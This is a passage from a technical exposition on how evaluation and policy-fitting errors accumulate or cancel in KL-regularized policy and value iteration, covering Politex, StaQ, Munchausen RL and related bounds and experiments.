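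With $m$ applications per round, up to a fraction $\gamma^m$ of the error in one estimate carries over into the next estimate. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $m=5$, this fraction is about 95%. If the policy hardly changes, the average error can then be up to $1/(1-\gamma^m)$, or about 20, times the average of the newly added errors. The average error still shrinks over the rounds if the new errors are fresh. Full policy iteration evaluates each policy from scratch, so it has no such carry-over.

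### Each state as an expert problem

Politex avoids the Bellman equation for the average estimate by measuring regret, the total shortfall of all the policies in a run. The proof starts from a known identity for the difference between two policies' values. In the discounted setting it is

$$v_*(s)-v_{\pi_k}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_*}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\sum_a\big(\pi_*(a|S_t)-\pi_k(a|S_t)\big)\,q_{\pi_k}(S_t,a)\,\Big|\,S_0=s\Big].$$

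The right side sums, over the states the optimal policy visits, how much better its action choice is than that of $\pi_k$, as measured by the values of $\pi_k$. These visits are the same in every round, so one can sum over the rounds separately in each state. Each of these sums compares a changing policy with one fixed choice, which is the expert-advice problem that Politex solves in each state.

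The softmax of summed estimates has a guarantee for this problem that holds for any sequence of estimates. If the estimates in a state never differ by more than $R$ between actions, the total shortfall after $K$ rounds, measured by the estimates, is at most

$$\lambda\ln|\mathcal A|+\frac{KR^2}{8\lambda}.$$

With the best choice of $\lambda$, this is $R\sqrt{K\ln|\mathcal A|/2}$. Replacing the true values in the identity by $q_k-\epsilon_k$ then bounds the average loss over the run:

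$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\big(v_*-v_{\pi_k}\big)\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(R\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal A|}{2K}}+\max_s\Big|\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\sum_a(\pi_k-\pi_*)\,\epsilon_k\Big|\Big).$$

The bound averages the errors before taking the absolute value, and multiplies the result by a single factor of the horizon. The program chooses $\pi_k$ before it draws the noise in $\epsilon_k$, so if the noise has mean zero given everything that came before, the error term shrinks towards zero. Unlike the theorem for value iteration, this argument doesn't require a KL penalty in the value estimate.

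This error term weights the errors by the current policy, so it is not quite the average error of each action. If an estimator always overrates the actions that the current policy favours, the error for any fixed action may still average to zero as the policy changes, but the sum of $\pi_k\epsilon_k$ over actions is positive in every round and does not cancel.

RL Theory's lecture notes *From API to Politex* describe an example in which least-squares policy iteration, an unpenalised method, alternates between its initial policy and another one. Its loss stays on the order of the approximation error times the squared horizon. In the same example, Politex reduces the dependence on the horizon from quadratic to linear.

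The regret guarantee is weaker than the one for value iteration in two ways. First, it covers the average over all rounds, so the last policy could be worse. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues therefore state their result for exact values for a policy picked at random from the run. Second, the bound shrinks slowly. With four actions, $\gamma=0.99$ and $R=100$, the best $\lambda$ for 10,000 rounds is about 3,000, and the bound is still 83 even without errors. The bound takes about 69 million rounds to fall below 1.

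Much of this slowness comes from the expert guarantee, which allows the estimates to change arbitrarily from round to round, whereas exact policy iteration improves the policy steadily. *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (Cen, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) cites a bound for the exact KL-penalised method. Under this bound, when $\lambda$ is small, the method reaches a loss of $\Delta$ in about $2/((1-\gamma)^2\Delta)$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors, which is 20,000 rounds for $\gamma=0.99$ and $\Delta=1$.

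### From the error of each estimate to the error of their average

The original Politex analysis did not use the cancellation. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues study average reward. Their program acts for $T$ steps and updates its policy only at the end of each phase of $L$ steps. They bound the error of each phase's estimate separately, by a fixed approximation error $\epsilon_0$ plus noise of order $1/\sqrt L$. The noise adds about $T/\sqrt L$ to the total regret. Longer phases reduce this term but allow fewer policy updates, which adds about $\sqrt{TL}$. The two terms balance at $L=\sqrt T$, where the regret is of order $T^{3/4}$, plus $\epsilon_0T$ for the approximation error.

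Hao, Lazic and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Approximate Policy Iteration*, lowered the regret bound to order $T^{2/3}$. Because successive value functions are similar, their method uses the latest estimate to predict the next one, which reduces the regret from learning and allows phases of order $T^{2/3}$ steps. They still bound each phase's error separately.

Lazić and colleagues changed this in *Improved Regret Bound and Experience Replay in Regularized Policy Iteration*. The optimal policy is the same in every phase, so the errors under that policy add up to the number of phases times the error of the average estimate. They bound this error directly, and do the same for the average state value under the policies actually used.

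Ignoring constants, if $T=10^8$ steps are split into 10,000 phases of 10,000 steps, each estimate has noise of about 0.01. Counting this error in full at every step gives a regret of $10^6$, or $T^{3/4}$. But the average of the 10,000 estimates has noise of only about 0.0001, which contributes $10^4$, or $\sqrt T$. The noise in the average depends on the total amount of data and very little on the phase length, so phases can be much shorter. Lazić and colleagues use a length of order $\ln T$, which also reduces the regret from learning to order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. They complete the proof by showing that the rewards received along the way stay close to the policies' long-run averages, because the policies change slowly.

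Their theorem holds with high probability under three conditions:

- Every policy forgets its starting state at least as fast as some common geometric rate. This condition is called uniform mixing.
- The estimates for different actions in a state never differ by more than a fixed amount.
- The error of the average estimate, weighted by how often the optimal policy visits each state, shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$ over $K$ phases.

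The last condition assumes that the errors cancel. Lazić and colleagues prove this for linear value functions, under two further assumptions. Every policy's value function must be exactly linear in known features, which rules out the approximation error $\epsilon_0$ that Politex allows. The data from every policy must also cover all directions of the feature space. To keep the samples nearly independent, the proof uses only data from separated blocks within each phase.

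Lazić and colleagues name the coverage assumption, which removes the need to explore, as the main limitation of their result. Abbasi-Yadkori, Lazić and colleagues (2019) call it often unrealistic in *Exploration-Enhanced Politex*. They require only one exploratory policy, known in advance, and run it in short segments between the other policies. The regret then rises to order $T^{4/5}$, although that analysis again counts each phase's error separately.

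### A bound for the latest policy

Davey and colleagues instead track the errors from round to round, which gives a bound for the latest policy. They analyse policy iteration with an entropy bonus and a KL penalty toward the previous policy, so $h_k$ is again the exponentially weighted average of past estimates and the policy is a softmax of $h_k/\tau$. StaQ stores only a limited number of estimates, but the analysis starts with the full average. The value of a policy includes the entropy bonus but not the KL penalty.

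Their proof needs a link between the values of successive policies, and policy improvement supplies it. With exact values, the new policy is at least as good as the old one in every state. With errors, it can be worse, because the update may move probability towards overrated actions. The old policy was a possible choice in the update and would have incurred no KL penalty. The new policy must therefore score at least as well on the estimated values plus entropy. Subtracting the error from the estimate gives

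$$q_{\pi_{k+1}}^\tau\ge q_{\pi_k}^\tau-d_k,\qquad d_k=\gamma N_{\pi_{k+1}}P\sum_a(\pi_{k+1}-\pi_k)\,\epsilon_k,$$

where $N_{\pi_{k+1}}$ adds up the losses along the new policy's path. The published lemma has the opposite sign in $d_k$, but its proof gives this one.

For example, suppose the update moves 10 percentage points of probability from an action underrated by 0.1 to one overrated by 0.1. The sum over actions is then 0.02. If the same happens in every state, $d_k$ is $99\times0.02=1.98$ at $\gamma=0.99$.

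An error that is equal for all actions in a state adds nothing to $d_k$, because the probability changes sum to zero, and it does not affect the softmax. Policy iteration evaluates each new policy from scratch, so such an error never changes any later policy, even if its size differs between states. It can do harm in value iteration, where if the program overrates every action in a state by 1, the next Bellman step makes an action that leads there look better by 0.99.

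*Learning Policy from a Single Trajectory in Average-Reward Markov Decision Process* (2026) uses part of this fact by limiting only the gap between the largest and smallest error, so an error that is the same everywhere counts as zero.

Theorem 4.4 in StaQ combines the evaluation errors and the improvement errors in one moving average. With the index that its proof gives, this average is

$$E_j=(1-\beta)\sum_{i=0}^{j}\beta^{j-i}\Big(\epsilon_i-\gamma P_{\pi_i}\big(\epsilon_{i-1}+d_{i-1}\big)\Big),$$

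where errors before the first round count as zero. Apart from terms that fade with the start, the theorem bounds the distance between $h_k$ and the optimal regularized values by $\sum_{i=0}^k\gamma^i\|E_{k-i}\|$. The policy's loss is at most $2/(1-\gamma)$ times that distance, so the bound has a squared horizon, like the one for value iteration with both penalties.

The error $\epsilon_{i-1}$ appears because the proof replaces the new policy's value with the previous estimate, which contains that error. The rest of the proof follows the recursion for value iteration with both penalties. Leaving the KL penalty out of the value can only make the next-state values larger. This turns the equation into an inequality in the useful direction, because this half of the argument limits how far the average estimate can fall below the optimum. Evaluation with the entropy bonus alone is therefore enough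 here.

The published proof does not limit how far the average estimate can lie above the optimum, which is why the bound for value iteration fails in the single-state example with alternating errors. This gap is easy to close in policy iteration, because each estimate is the value of an actual policy plus an error, and no policy's value exceeds the optimum. The average estimate can therefore exceed the optimum by at most the moving average of the $\epsilon_i$, plus a decaying term from the initialization. With this upper limit added to the proof, the distance is at most the larger of the theorem's sum and the size of that moving average.

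The evaluation errors in $E_j$ can cancel, but the improvement errors mostly cannot, even if the noise is fresh each round. The update moves probability towards actions whose latest error is positive, so $d_k$ tends to be positive in every round. For two equally good actions with probability 0.5 each and independent noise of standard deviation 0.1, a greedy update produces an expected improvement error of 0.056 per state visited. The error is about 0.005 with $\lambda+\tau=1$ and about 0.0005 with $\lambda+\tau=10$. The previous-policy penalty thus reduces evaluation errors by averaging them, but it reduces improvement errors by keeping the policy's steps small.

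Davey and colleagues say that "one hopes" some penalty strength lowers the total floor without slowing the algorithm too much, but they do not prove that the floor must fall.

### Why other analyses favour no penalty

Cen and colleagues study the same combination of penalties as a natural policy gradient method, a gradient method that takes account of how each step changes the policy's action probabilities. Their learning rate sets $\beta$, and its largest allowed value corresponds to $\lambda=0$, where only the entropy bonus remains. They assume that no estimate is ever off by more than $\epsilon$. Zhan, Cen and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Mirror Descent for Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, restate the resulting error floor, which in terms of $\beta$ is

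$$\frac{\gamma\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\Big(2+\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)(1-\beta)}\Big).$$

At $\beta=0$ this is the classical bound, and it grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches 1. The guaranteed convergence is also fastest at $\beta=0$, because each round multiplies the starting error by $1-(1-\beta)(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.99$, this factor is 0.99 for $\beta=0$ and 0.999 for $\beta=0.9$. So $\lambda=0$ appears to be the best choice for both the bound and the speed.

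Zhan and colleagues show that the growth of the floor comes from the proof. With an entropy bonus, they obtain

$$\frac{\gamma\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\Big(2+\frac{\gamma\epsilon}{\tau(1-\gamma)}\Big),$$

which does not depend on $\lambda$. At $\gamma=0.99$, $\tau=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.0001$, it is about 208 times $\epsilon$ for every $\beta$, compared with 19,800 times $\epsilon$ in the classical bound. The improvement comes from the entropy bonus, which makes small errors less costly. The penalty on leaving the previous policy still brings no benefit in this bound, and it slows the guaranteed convergence.

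Theory also partly supports the slowdown, because the analysis by Davey and colleagues gives a slower rate, but only when $\beta$ exceeds $\gamma$.

The preference for $\lambda=0$ and the earlier results on averaging concern different sets of errors, though Davey and colleagues describe them as contradictory. If only the size of each error is limited, the same error can recur in every round, and averaging does not reduce it. Any guarantee that covers every sequence within the limit must cover this one, for which a larger $\lambda$ only delays convergence. The bound by Davey and colleagues depends on the actual sequence of errors, so it is smaller when the errors cancel.

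For a one-step choice between two actions with $\tau=0.1$, the table compares the long-run effect on the log-odds of a persistent error of 0.1 in the estimated difference with that of fresh noise of standard deviation 0.1. It also gives the floor from Cen and colleagues for a process with $\gamma=0.99$.

| $\beta$ | Floor in Cen and colleagues, as a multiple of $\epsilon$ | Log-odds error from the persistent error | Standard deviation of the log-odds from fresh noise |
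|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19,800 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | about 196,000 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 0.99 | about 1,960,000 | 1 | 0.07 |

Allowing random errors does not by itself change the conclusion. Zhan and colleagues note that their theorem also holds if the expected size of each error, and of its square, is bounded. This condition still applies to the size of each error before averaging, so mean-zero noise counts as much as a constant bias of the same size.

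More recent work often keeps the uniform condition. *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026) assumes a single maximum error for all rounds, as does *On the Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Evaluation* (2025) in a bound for estimates with errors. The latter gets fast convergence by weakening the penalty quickly enough that the loss from not being greedy shrinks geometrically. The method converges faster but loses the averaging, because the policy then nearly follows the latest estimate.

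## Which errors cancel, and which remain?

Averaging reduces errors that are independent from round to round and leaves persistent errors intact. Errors that change slowly between rounds also shrink, but much less than independent ones. A trained network's errors are probably a mixture of all three kinds, so the benefit of averaging depends on how large each part is.

### Three parts of the evaluation error

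For each state and action, the error in round $k$ can be written as

$$\epsilon_k = b + c_k + \xi_k.$$

Here $b$ is the persistent part and $\xi_k$ is the fresh part. Averaging over $k$ rounds reduces the standard deviation of the fresh part from $\sigma$ to $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$. The correlated part $c_k$ averages to zero in the long run, but its values in neighbouring rounds are similar.

Fresh noise must have mean zero given the history of the run, meaning every earlier sample, estimate and policy. Statisticians call such noise a martingale difference sequence. It need not be independent of the history, which may affect how large the noise is as long as its mean stays zero.

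The sampled version of Dynamic Policy Programming meets this condition. In each round, the algorithm fixes its current preferences before drawing a new next state for every state-action pair, so the sampled target is right on average. Azar and colleagues also had to prove that the errors stay bounded, since noise that grows without limit need not average out. With rewards up to 1, four actions, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=0.1$, their bound allows a single error as large as 255, although no policy has a value above 100.

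A program that draws one batch of samples and reuses it in every round violates the condition from the second round on, because the batch is then part of the history. Suppose the value of the next state has a standard deviation of 10 and the batch holds 100 samples per state-action pair. The error then has a standard deviation of about 1. Once the estimates settle, the error barely changes between rounds, so averaging barely reduces it. With 100 new samples per pair in each of 1,000 rounds, the average error would have a standard deviation of about 0.03. A single batch of 100,000 samples per pair would do equally well, so the gain comes from the additional data.

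An error $b$ that is the same in every round, such as a reward model always overrating the same answers, has the same effect as adding $b$ to the reward. Value iteration then finds the best policy for the wrong reward, with or without the KL penalty. If $|b|\le 0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, that policy loses at most $2\times0.01/(1-\gamma)=2$. The squared horizon in the classical bound arises only when errors change between rounds, as they do on the staircase.

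The table applies Theorem 1 of Vieillard and colleagues to all three parts of the error, for the earlier process with 10,000 state-action pairs and $\gamma=0.99$. The fresh and correlated parts each have a standard deviation of 0.1, the correlation between successive values of $c_k$ is 0.9, and the persistent part is at most 0.01.

| Rounds | Loss allowed by the fresh part | By the correlated part | By the persistent part |
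|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.92 | 4.0 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 0.29 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 2 |

The persistent part is only a tenth as large as the noise in a single round, but after 100,000 rounds it allows more loss than the other two parts together.

### What correlation costs

Suppose errors in successive rounds have correlation $\rho$, and errors $n$ rounds apart have correlation $\rho^n$. Over many rounds, the variance of the average is then approximately

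$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\big(1+2\rho+2\rho^2+\dots\big)=\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\cdot\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

At $\rho=0.9$ the last factor is 19, so 1,000 rounds reduce the error only as much as about 53 independent ones would. In the earlier example of two actions whose values differ by 0.1, the chance that the average ranks them wrongly after 1,000 rounds rises from 1.3% to 30%. Getting it back to 1.3% takes about 19,000 rounds. The error still shrinks as $1/\sqrt{k}$, but with a larger constant.

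If errors tend to alternate in sign, they cancel faster than independent ones. At $\rho=-0.5$, 1,000 rounds are worth about 3,000.

Correlation does more damage when the program also uses a fixed-reference penalty, because the moving average then covers only a limited number of rounds. Factories use the same kind of average to monitor production, and *EWMA control chart limits for first- and second-order autoregressive progresses* (2008) derives its variance for correlated measurements. For the pattern above, the calculation is short. The moving average follows $E_k=\beta E_{k-1}+(1-\beta)\epsilon_k$. Let $C$ be the long-run covariance of $E_k$ with $\epsilon_k$. The covariance of $E_{k-1}$ with $\epsilon_k$ is then $\rho C$, which gives two equations:

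$$C=\beta\rho C+(1-\beta)\sigma^2,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(E)=\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(E)+(1-\beta)^2\sigma^2+2\beta(1-\beta)\rho C.$$

Solving them yields

$$\mathrm{Var}(E)=\sigma^2\cdot\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}\cdot\frac{1+\rho\beta}{1-\rho\beta}.$$

| Correlation $\rho$ | Independent rounds that 1,000 rounds are worth | Variance left at $\beta=0.9$ | At $\beta=0.99$ | At $\beta=0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
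| 0 | 1,000 | 5.3% | 0.50% | 0.05% |
| 0.5 | 334 | 14% | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| 0.9 | 53 | 50% | 8.7% | 0.94% |
| 0.99 | 5.6 | 91% | 50% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With $\beta=0.9$ and $\rho=0.9$, averaging only halves the variance, whereas it cuts the variance of independent errors to about 5% of its original value. The typical error shrinks by 29%, compared with 77% for independent errors, and the error floor in Theorem 2 falls in proportion.

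When $\beta$ and $\rho$ are both close to 1, the share of the variance that remains after averaging is roughly $(1-\beta)/\big((1-\beta)+(1-\rho)\big)$. To remove most of the variance, the average must therefore span many more iterations than the errors last. Setting $\beta=0.99$ removes over 90% of the variance when $\rho=0.9$, but only half when $\rho=0.99$.

### Where the dependence comes from

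Davey and colleagues give two reasons to expect correlated errors in deep reinforcement learning. One is that programs usually continue training the value network from the previous round's weights rather than starting from scratch, so any error the new training does not remove carries over. If each round removed a tenth of the old error and added new noise, $\rho$ would be 0.9.

The other reason is overlapping data. Many programs keep recent experience in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly. In the main StaQ experiments, the buffer holds 50,000 steps and the program completes a value estimate every 5,000 steps. Each estimate therefore draws on about ten rounds of data and shares 90% of that data with the previous estimate.

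This overlap does less harm than the correlation suggests. Suppose that all the error came from noise in the data and that each estimate weighted its ten rounds equally. Each estimate would then have a tenth of the variance it has without the buffer, but a long run would also contain only a tenth as many independent estimates. The two effects cancel, so the average over the run would be as noisy as without a buffer. Replay and the previous-policy penalty are therefore partly redundant, and their benefits do not simply multiply.

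A third source is the error of a value model that cannot represent the true values. This error drifts slowly while the policy and its values are changing, then persists once the policy settles. A stronger penalty for moving away from the previous policy can make the errors more correlated across rounds, because the policy, its data and the values to be fitted then change less from one round to the next.

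Averaging can still work when the model is limited. Azar and colleagues tested a version of Dynamic Policy Programming with only 20 fixed basis functions on a problem of when to replace a worn product, drawing new samples in every round. They compared it with fitted Q-iteration, a form of value iteration without the penalty. With 50 samples per round, the results of Dynamic Policy Programming varied between runs about as much as those of fitted Q-iteration with 500. Both methods came close to the optimal policy when they had many samples, so the 20 functions probably left little persistent error. The discount factor of 0.6 also made the problem easier, because it gives a horizon of only 2.5 steps.

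Errors also depend on the policy, because it determines which states supply data. Kitamura and Yonetani (2021) showed this in *ShinRL*, a software library for small test problems. They used deep Q-learning to train two programs on MountainCar, where a car must build up speed to climb out of a valley. One program took a random action 10% of the time, and the other never did. Both solved the task with similar training losses. The program without random actions visited few states and underestimated the optimal values in many places, while the other visited nearly every reachable state and overestimated them. Training two value networks on different samples, a standard remedy for overestimation, made the estimates more accurate except for actions the program had not tried.

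These figures measure how far the estimates are from the optimal values, so they include errors passed on from earlier rounds. Still, fresh noise would not be expected to produce errors in the same direction across many states, and these errors were not visible in the rewards or the training losses.

An error that depends on the policy can also reinforce itself. Suppose the better of two actions is worth 0.05 more than the other, and the estimator overrates each action by 0.1 times its current probability. If early noise pushes the worse action's probability above 75%, its estimate is higher on average, and each further round strengthens the preference. The average error then approaches a fixed value instead of zero, and which action it favours depends on noise in the early rounds. Errors can also shrink when a program collects accurate data on the actions it takes, because trying an overrated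 action corrects its estimate. The error then disappears faster than averaging alone would remove it.

### A direct measurement of cancellation

It is hard to check whether a neural network's errors cancel, because computing the errors requires the exact values. For small problems, ShinRL calculates these values from a full table of the transitions and rewards for every state-action pair.

Kitamura and Yonetani tested value iteration on a maze, adding new zero-mean Gaussian noise to the estimates in every round. The version with a penalty for moving away from the previous policy easily reached the optimum despite the noise, and an entropy bonus mattered less. This agrees with the theory, but because the noise was new each round, the experiment did not test errors that persist across rounds.

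Davey and colleagues instead measured the errors a neural network makes by itself. They ran value iteration with both penalties on two standard control tasks, MountainCar and Pendulum. In each round, they trained the network for 5,000 gradient steps on targets computed from the previous estimate. The policy update was exact in every state, so there was no policy-fitting error. With $\lambda=1$ and $\tau=0.03$, the averaging weight was about 0.97.

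The experiment measured the error after each round by subtracting the exact value of the current policy from the network's estimate. It then compared the largest entry of the latest error with the largest entry of a weighted average of the last $M$ errors, for several values of $M$. Averaged over 50 runs, the largest entry of the weighted average fell below that of the latest error as training went on. The errors therefore partly cancel even when the network and its data carry over from round to round.

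The result does not show how much of the error cancels. At this averaging weight, the averaged error would be about 12% as large as the latest one if all errors were uncorrelated, and about 47% as large if successive errors had a correlation of 0.9. The averaged error would be smaller than the latest one in both cases, so the comparison rules out only a purely persistent error. Davey and colleagues plot the difference between the two sizes but do not estimate the correlation or the persistent part.

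The measured error also differs from the error in the value iteration theorems, which is the difference between each estimate and a single exact Bellman step from the previous estimate. The measured error is the difference from the policy's full value, so it includes up to a fraction $\gamma$ of the previous estimate's error. This carried-over error makes the measured errors more alike from round to round, so the newly added errors may cancel better than the test suggests.

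The MountainCar result goes beyond the theory of sampling noise in one respect. Gymnasium's documentation of the standard version, *Mountain Car*, describes the task as deterministic apart from the starting position. A sampled next state then has no sampling error, so the errors must come mainly from fitting the network and from uneven data. The proof by Azar and colleagues does not show that such errors cancel.

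Both tasks are very small. EnvPool's *Classic Control* describes Pendulum as the task of swinging a pendulum up and keeping it upright. In MountainCar, the state is the car's position and velocity, and there are three actions. A grid of 100 positions by 100 velocities would give MountainCar 10,000 states and 30,000 state-action pairs, few enough to list. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible two-token continuations of a single prompt, too many for this method of computing exact errors.

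## What happens when the policy is a neural network?

A neural network can only approximate the policy given by a KL-penalised update. The resulting policy-fitting errors enter the same sum as the evaluation errors, and a stronger previous-policy penalty gives them more weight. Some methods avoid fitting a policy network by moving the penalty into the reward, training a network on the average of the value estimates, or storing many past value networks. These methods score better than unpenalised ones in video games and on most small control tasks, but averaging is not the only possible reason.

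### How fitting errors add up

The exact update multiplies the old policy by $e^{q_k/\lambda}$. In general, no choice of network weights represents this product exactly, and *Generalized Munchausen Reinforcement Learning using Tsallis KL Divergence* (2023) gives this as a reason KL-regularized value iteration is hard to implement. Computing the policy exactly would require every past value network. Programs therefore train a policy network to approximate it, and the next update starts from that network, including its error.

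The following calculation is a sketch, not a published theorem. Let $\delta_k$ be the log-probability under the fitted policy minus the log-probability under the prescribed one. Apart from the rescaling term,

$$\ln\pi_{k+1}=\ln\pi_k+\frac{q_k}{\lambda}+\delta_k, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi_{k+1}\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\frac1\lambda\sum_{j=0}^{k}\big(q_j+\lambda\delta_j\big)\Big).$$

The fitted policy is thus the exact softmax of a sum of altered estimates, $q_j+\lambda\delta_j$. Since $q_j$ contains the evaluation error $\epsilon_j$, the total error from round $j$ is $\epsilon_j+\lambda\delta_j$. Fitting errors that change from round to round partly cancel in the sum, but those that persist add up.

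The factor $\lambda$ appears because a stronger penalty makes each update smaller, so the same fitting error cancels a larger fraction of it. In the earlier example of two actions whose values differ by 0.1, each round should raise the log-odds of the better action by 0.01 at $\lambda=10$. If the network falls short by 0.01 in every round, the policy never learns to prefer that action. At $\lambda=1$ each round should raise the log-odds by 0.1, and the same error removes only a tenth of that increase.

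The value iteration theorem nearly carries over. If the value estimate includes the KL penalty, the altered estimates follow the same recursion as before, with the error

$$\epsilon_{k+1}+\lambda\delta_{k+1}-\gamma\lambda\,P\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{k+1}\|\bar\pi_{k+1}),$$

where $\bar\pi_{k+1}$ is the prescribed policy. The last term is never positive, so it cannot cancel across rounds, but it is small when the fit is good. At $\lambda=10$ and a typical $\delta$ of 0.01, the middle term is about 0.1 and the last about 0.0005.

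A larger obstacle is that the theorem needs bounded estimates and uses the largest error over all actions. Suppose the update prescribes a probability of 0.001 for some action and the network gives it 0.000001. This difference hardly affects the training loss, but $\delta$ is −6.9, which at $\lambda=10$ counts as much as a value error of −69.

If there is also a fixed-reference penalty, the combined error is $\epsilon_j+(\lambda+\tau)\delta_j$. A persistent fitting error then shifts the log-odds by at most $1/(1-\beta)$ times its size, which is 100 times its size at $\beta=0.99$.

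Zhan and colleagues prove a separate error floor for inexact updates. They measure the fitting error by $\epsilon_{\text{opt}}$, the most by which the fitted policy falls short of the best possible value of the penalised objective in any state. For KL and entropy penalties, this shortfall is $\lambda+\tau$ times the KL divergence of the fitted policy from the prescribed one. Even with perfect value estimates, their bound leaves a floor of

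$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big(1+\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)(1-\beta)}\Big)\,\epsilon_{\text{opt}}.$$

At $\gamma=0.99$ this is about 19,700 times $\epsilon_{\text{opt}}$ for $\beta=0$ and 196,000 times for $\beta=0.9$, so it also grows with the previous-policy penalty. Unlike in the sketch, the fitting error does not carry over into the next policy, because Zhan and colleagues' algorithm keeps an exact running average of the value estimates and starts each update from that average. The error still lowers the value of the policy that the algorithm evaluates next. Their bound uses only a limit on the size of each fitting error, so it cannot account for any cancellation between errors.

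### Moving the penalty into the reward

In *Munchausen Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Vieillard, Pietquin and Geist avoid a separate policy network by adding the log-probability of the chosen action to its reward. Because the program then learns partly from its own current policy, they named the method after Baron Munchausen, who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

Let $u_k$ be the output of the value network in round $k$. The policy is the softmax of $u_k/\lambda$, which a program can compute exactly when there are few actions. The next network learns

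$$u_{k+1}=r+\lambda\ln\pi_{k+1}+\gamma P\sum_a\pi_{k+1}\big(u_k-\lambda\ln\pi_{k+1}\big)+\epsilon_{k+1}.$$

The first logarithm is the addition to the reward, and the second is an ordinary entropy bonus for the next state. To see the hidden KL penalty, define $q_k=u_k-\lambda\ln\pi_k$. Moving $\lambda\ln\pi_{k+1}$ to the left side turns $u_{k+1}$ into $q_{k+1}$. On the right, replacing $u_k$ by $q_k+\lambda\ln\pi_k$ gives

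$$q_{k+1}=r+\gamma P\Big(\sum_a\pi_{k+1}q_k-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{k+1}\|\pi_k)\Big)+\epsilon_{k+1}.$$

The policy can be rewritten in the same way, since $e^{u_k/\lambda}$ is proportional to $\pi_k e^{q_k/\lambda}$. The result is exactly the penalised value iteration of the linear-horizon theorem. The network output contains the old log-policy, so the program does not need to store earlier networks.

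*$q$-Munchausen Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does the same rewriting when the program adds only a fraction of the log-policy to the reward. This gives a mixture of a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, and the fraction is the averaging weight $\beta$.

Vieillard, Pietquin and Geist conclude that the strong bounds apply to deep networks because the policy step has no error. This is correct, but the value network must now fit the log-policy as well as the reward and the future value, and any error in that fit becomes part of $\epsilon_k$. The theorem does not bound the size of this error.

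The main test added the log-policy term to DQN to make a method called M-DQN. On 60 Atari games, M-DQN had higher mean and median scores, relative to human players, than DQN and C51, a method that predicts the whole distribution of future reward. Adding the term to IQN, another distributional method, produced higher scores than Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN. The settings correspond to $\lambda=0.027$, $\tau=0.003$ and $\beta=0.9$.

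M-DQN departs from the exact scheme only in that it never lets the scaled log-policy fall below −1, for numerical stability. Once an action's output is more than about 1 below the best action's, evidence against it stops accumulating.

The comparison with DQN also involves a change of optimizer from RMSProp to Adam, which Vieillard, Pietquin and Geist acknowledge is not minor. They called the IQN version a new state of the art. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, disagreed in a published report because another method had already beaten both Rainbow and IQN. The reviewer added that the scores could not be compared with those in the original Rainbow and IQN papers because the game settings differed.

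### Training a network on the average

A second option is to train one network on the value estimates and another on their moving average. The second network, $h$, learns the target $\beta h_{k-1}+(1-\beta)q_k$ by least squares, and the policy is the softmax of $h/\tau$. Fitting errors build up here too. If the network misses its target by 0.01 in the same direction every round, $h$ ends up off by $0.01/(1-\beta)$, or 1 at $\beta=0.99$.

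The Munchausen network learns nearly the same function. Its output equals $h/(1-\beta)$, apart from a shift that is the same for all actions in a state. At $\beta=0.99$, it must therefore fit differences between actions that are 100 times as large as those in $h$. If both networks have the same relative accuracy, their errors affect the policy equally, and the main advantage of the Munchausen method is that it trains one network instead of two.

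Vieillard and colleagues compared the moving average with two ways of fitting a policy network. The direct version adjusts the network by gradient ascent on the penalised objective. The indirect version computes the prescribed policy from the previous policy network and the latest value estimate, then trains the new network to match it. They built all the variants on DQN, kept its tuned settings, and ran each with and without the penalties in the value estimate. They tested a grid of penalty strengths, with 10 random seeds on Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, and three on the Atari game Asterix. The score was the average return over all of training.

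All the variants beat DQN over a wide range of settings. For a given entropy bonus, medium to large values of $\beta$ usually worked best. The direct version did better overall, but the indirect version had the best single result on both tasks by a small margin. The moving average was more sensitive to its settings on Cartpole and less sensitive on Asterix, with a similar best score. Including the penalties in the value estimate widened the range of good settings, but made little difference without an entropy bonus. This suggests that the entropy term matters more in the value estimate than the KL term, although the telescoping proof depends on the KL term.

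A very strong KL penalty hurt the direct version on Asterix when there was no entropy bonus. The fitting-error sketch predicts this, but a policy that changes too slowly would also have a low average score over training. With three seeds, small differences between variants on Asterix are weak evidence that one is better than another.

The rounds in these experiments were also much shorter than those in the theory. On Cartpole, the program copied its networks every 100 steps and trained them every fourth step, so each round had only 25 gradient steps. Successive estimates were therefore almost the same network, and their errors were probably highly correlated. On Asterix, a round had 2,000 gradient steps.

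### Storing past value networks

Davey and colleagues avoid fitting the policy by storing the value networks themselves. Their algorithm, StaQ, keeps the last $M$ networks and computes

$$\pi_{k+1}\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\frac{w_0q_k+w_1q_{k-1}+\dots+w_{M-1}q_{k-M+1}}{\tau}\Big),\qquad w_i=\frac{(1-\beta)\,\beta^i}{1-\beta^M}.$$

To choose an action, the program runs all the stored networks on the current state and adds up their weighted outputs. After each round it stores the newest network and deletes the oldest. The update needs no training, so it introduces no fitting error.

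The factor $1/(1-\beta^M)$ makes the weights add up to 1. Without it, the policy would be too close to uniform even if every stored estimate were perfect. At $\beta=0.97$ and $M=50$, the policy's log-odds would be 22% too small without the factor.

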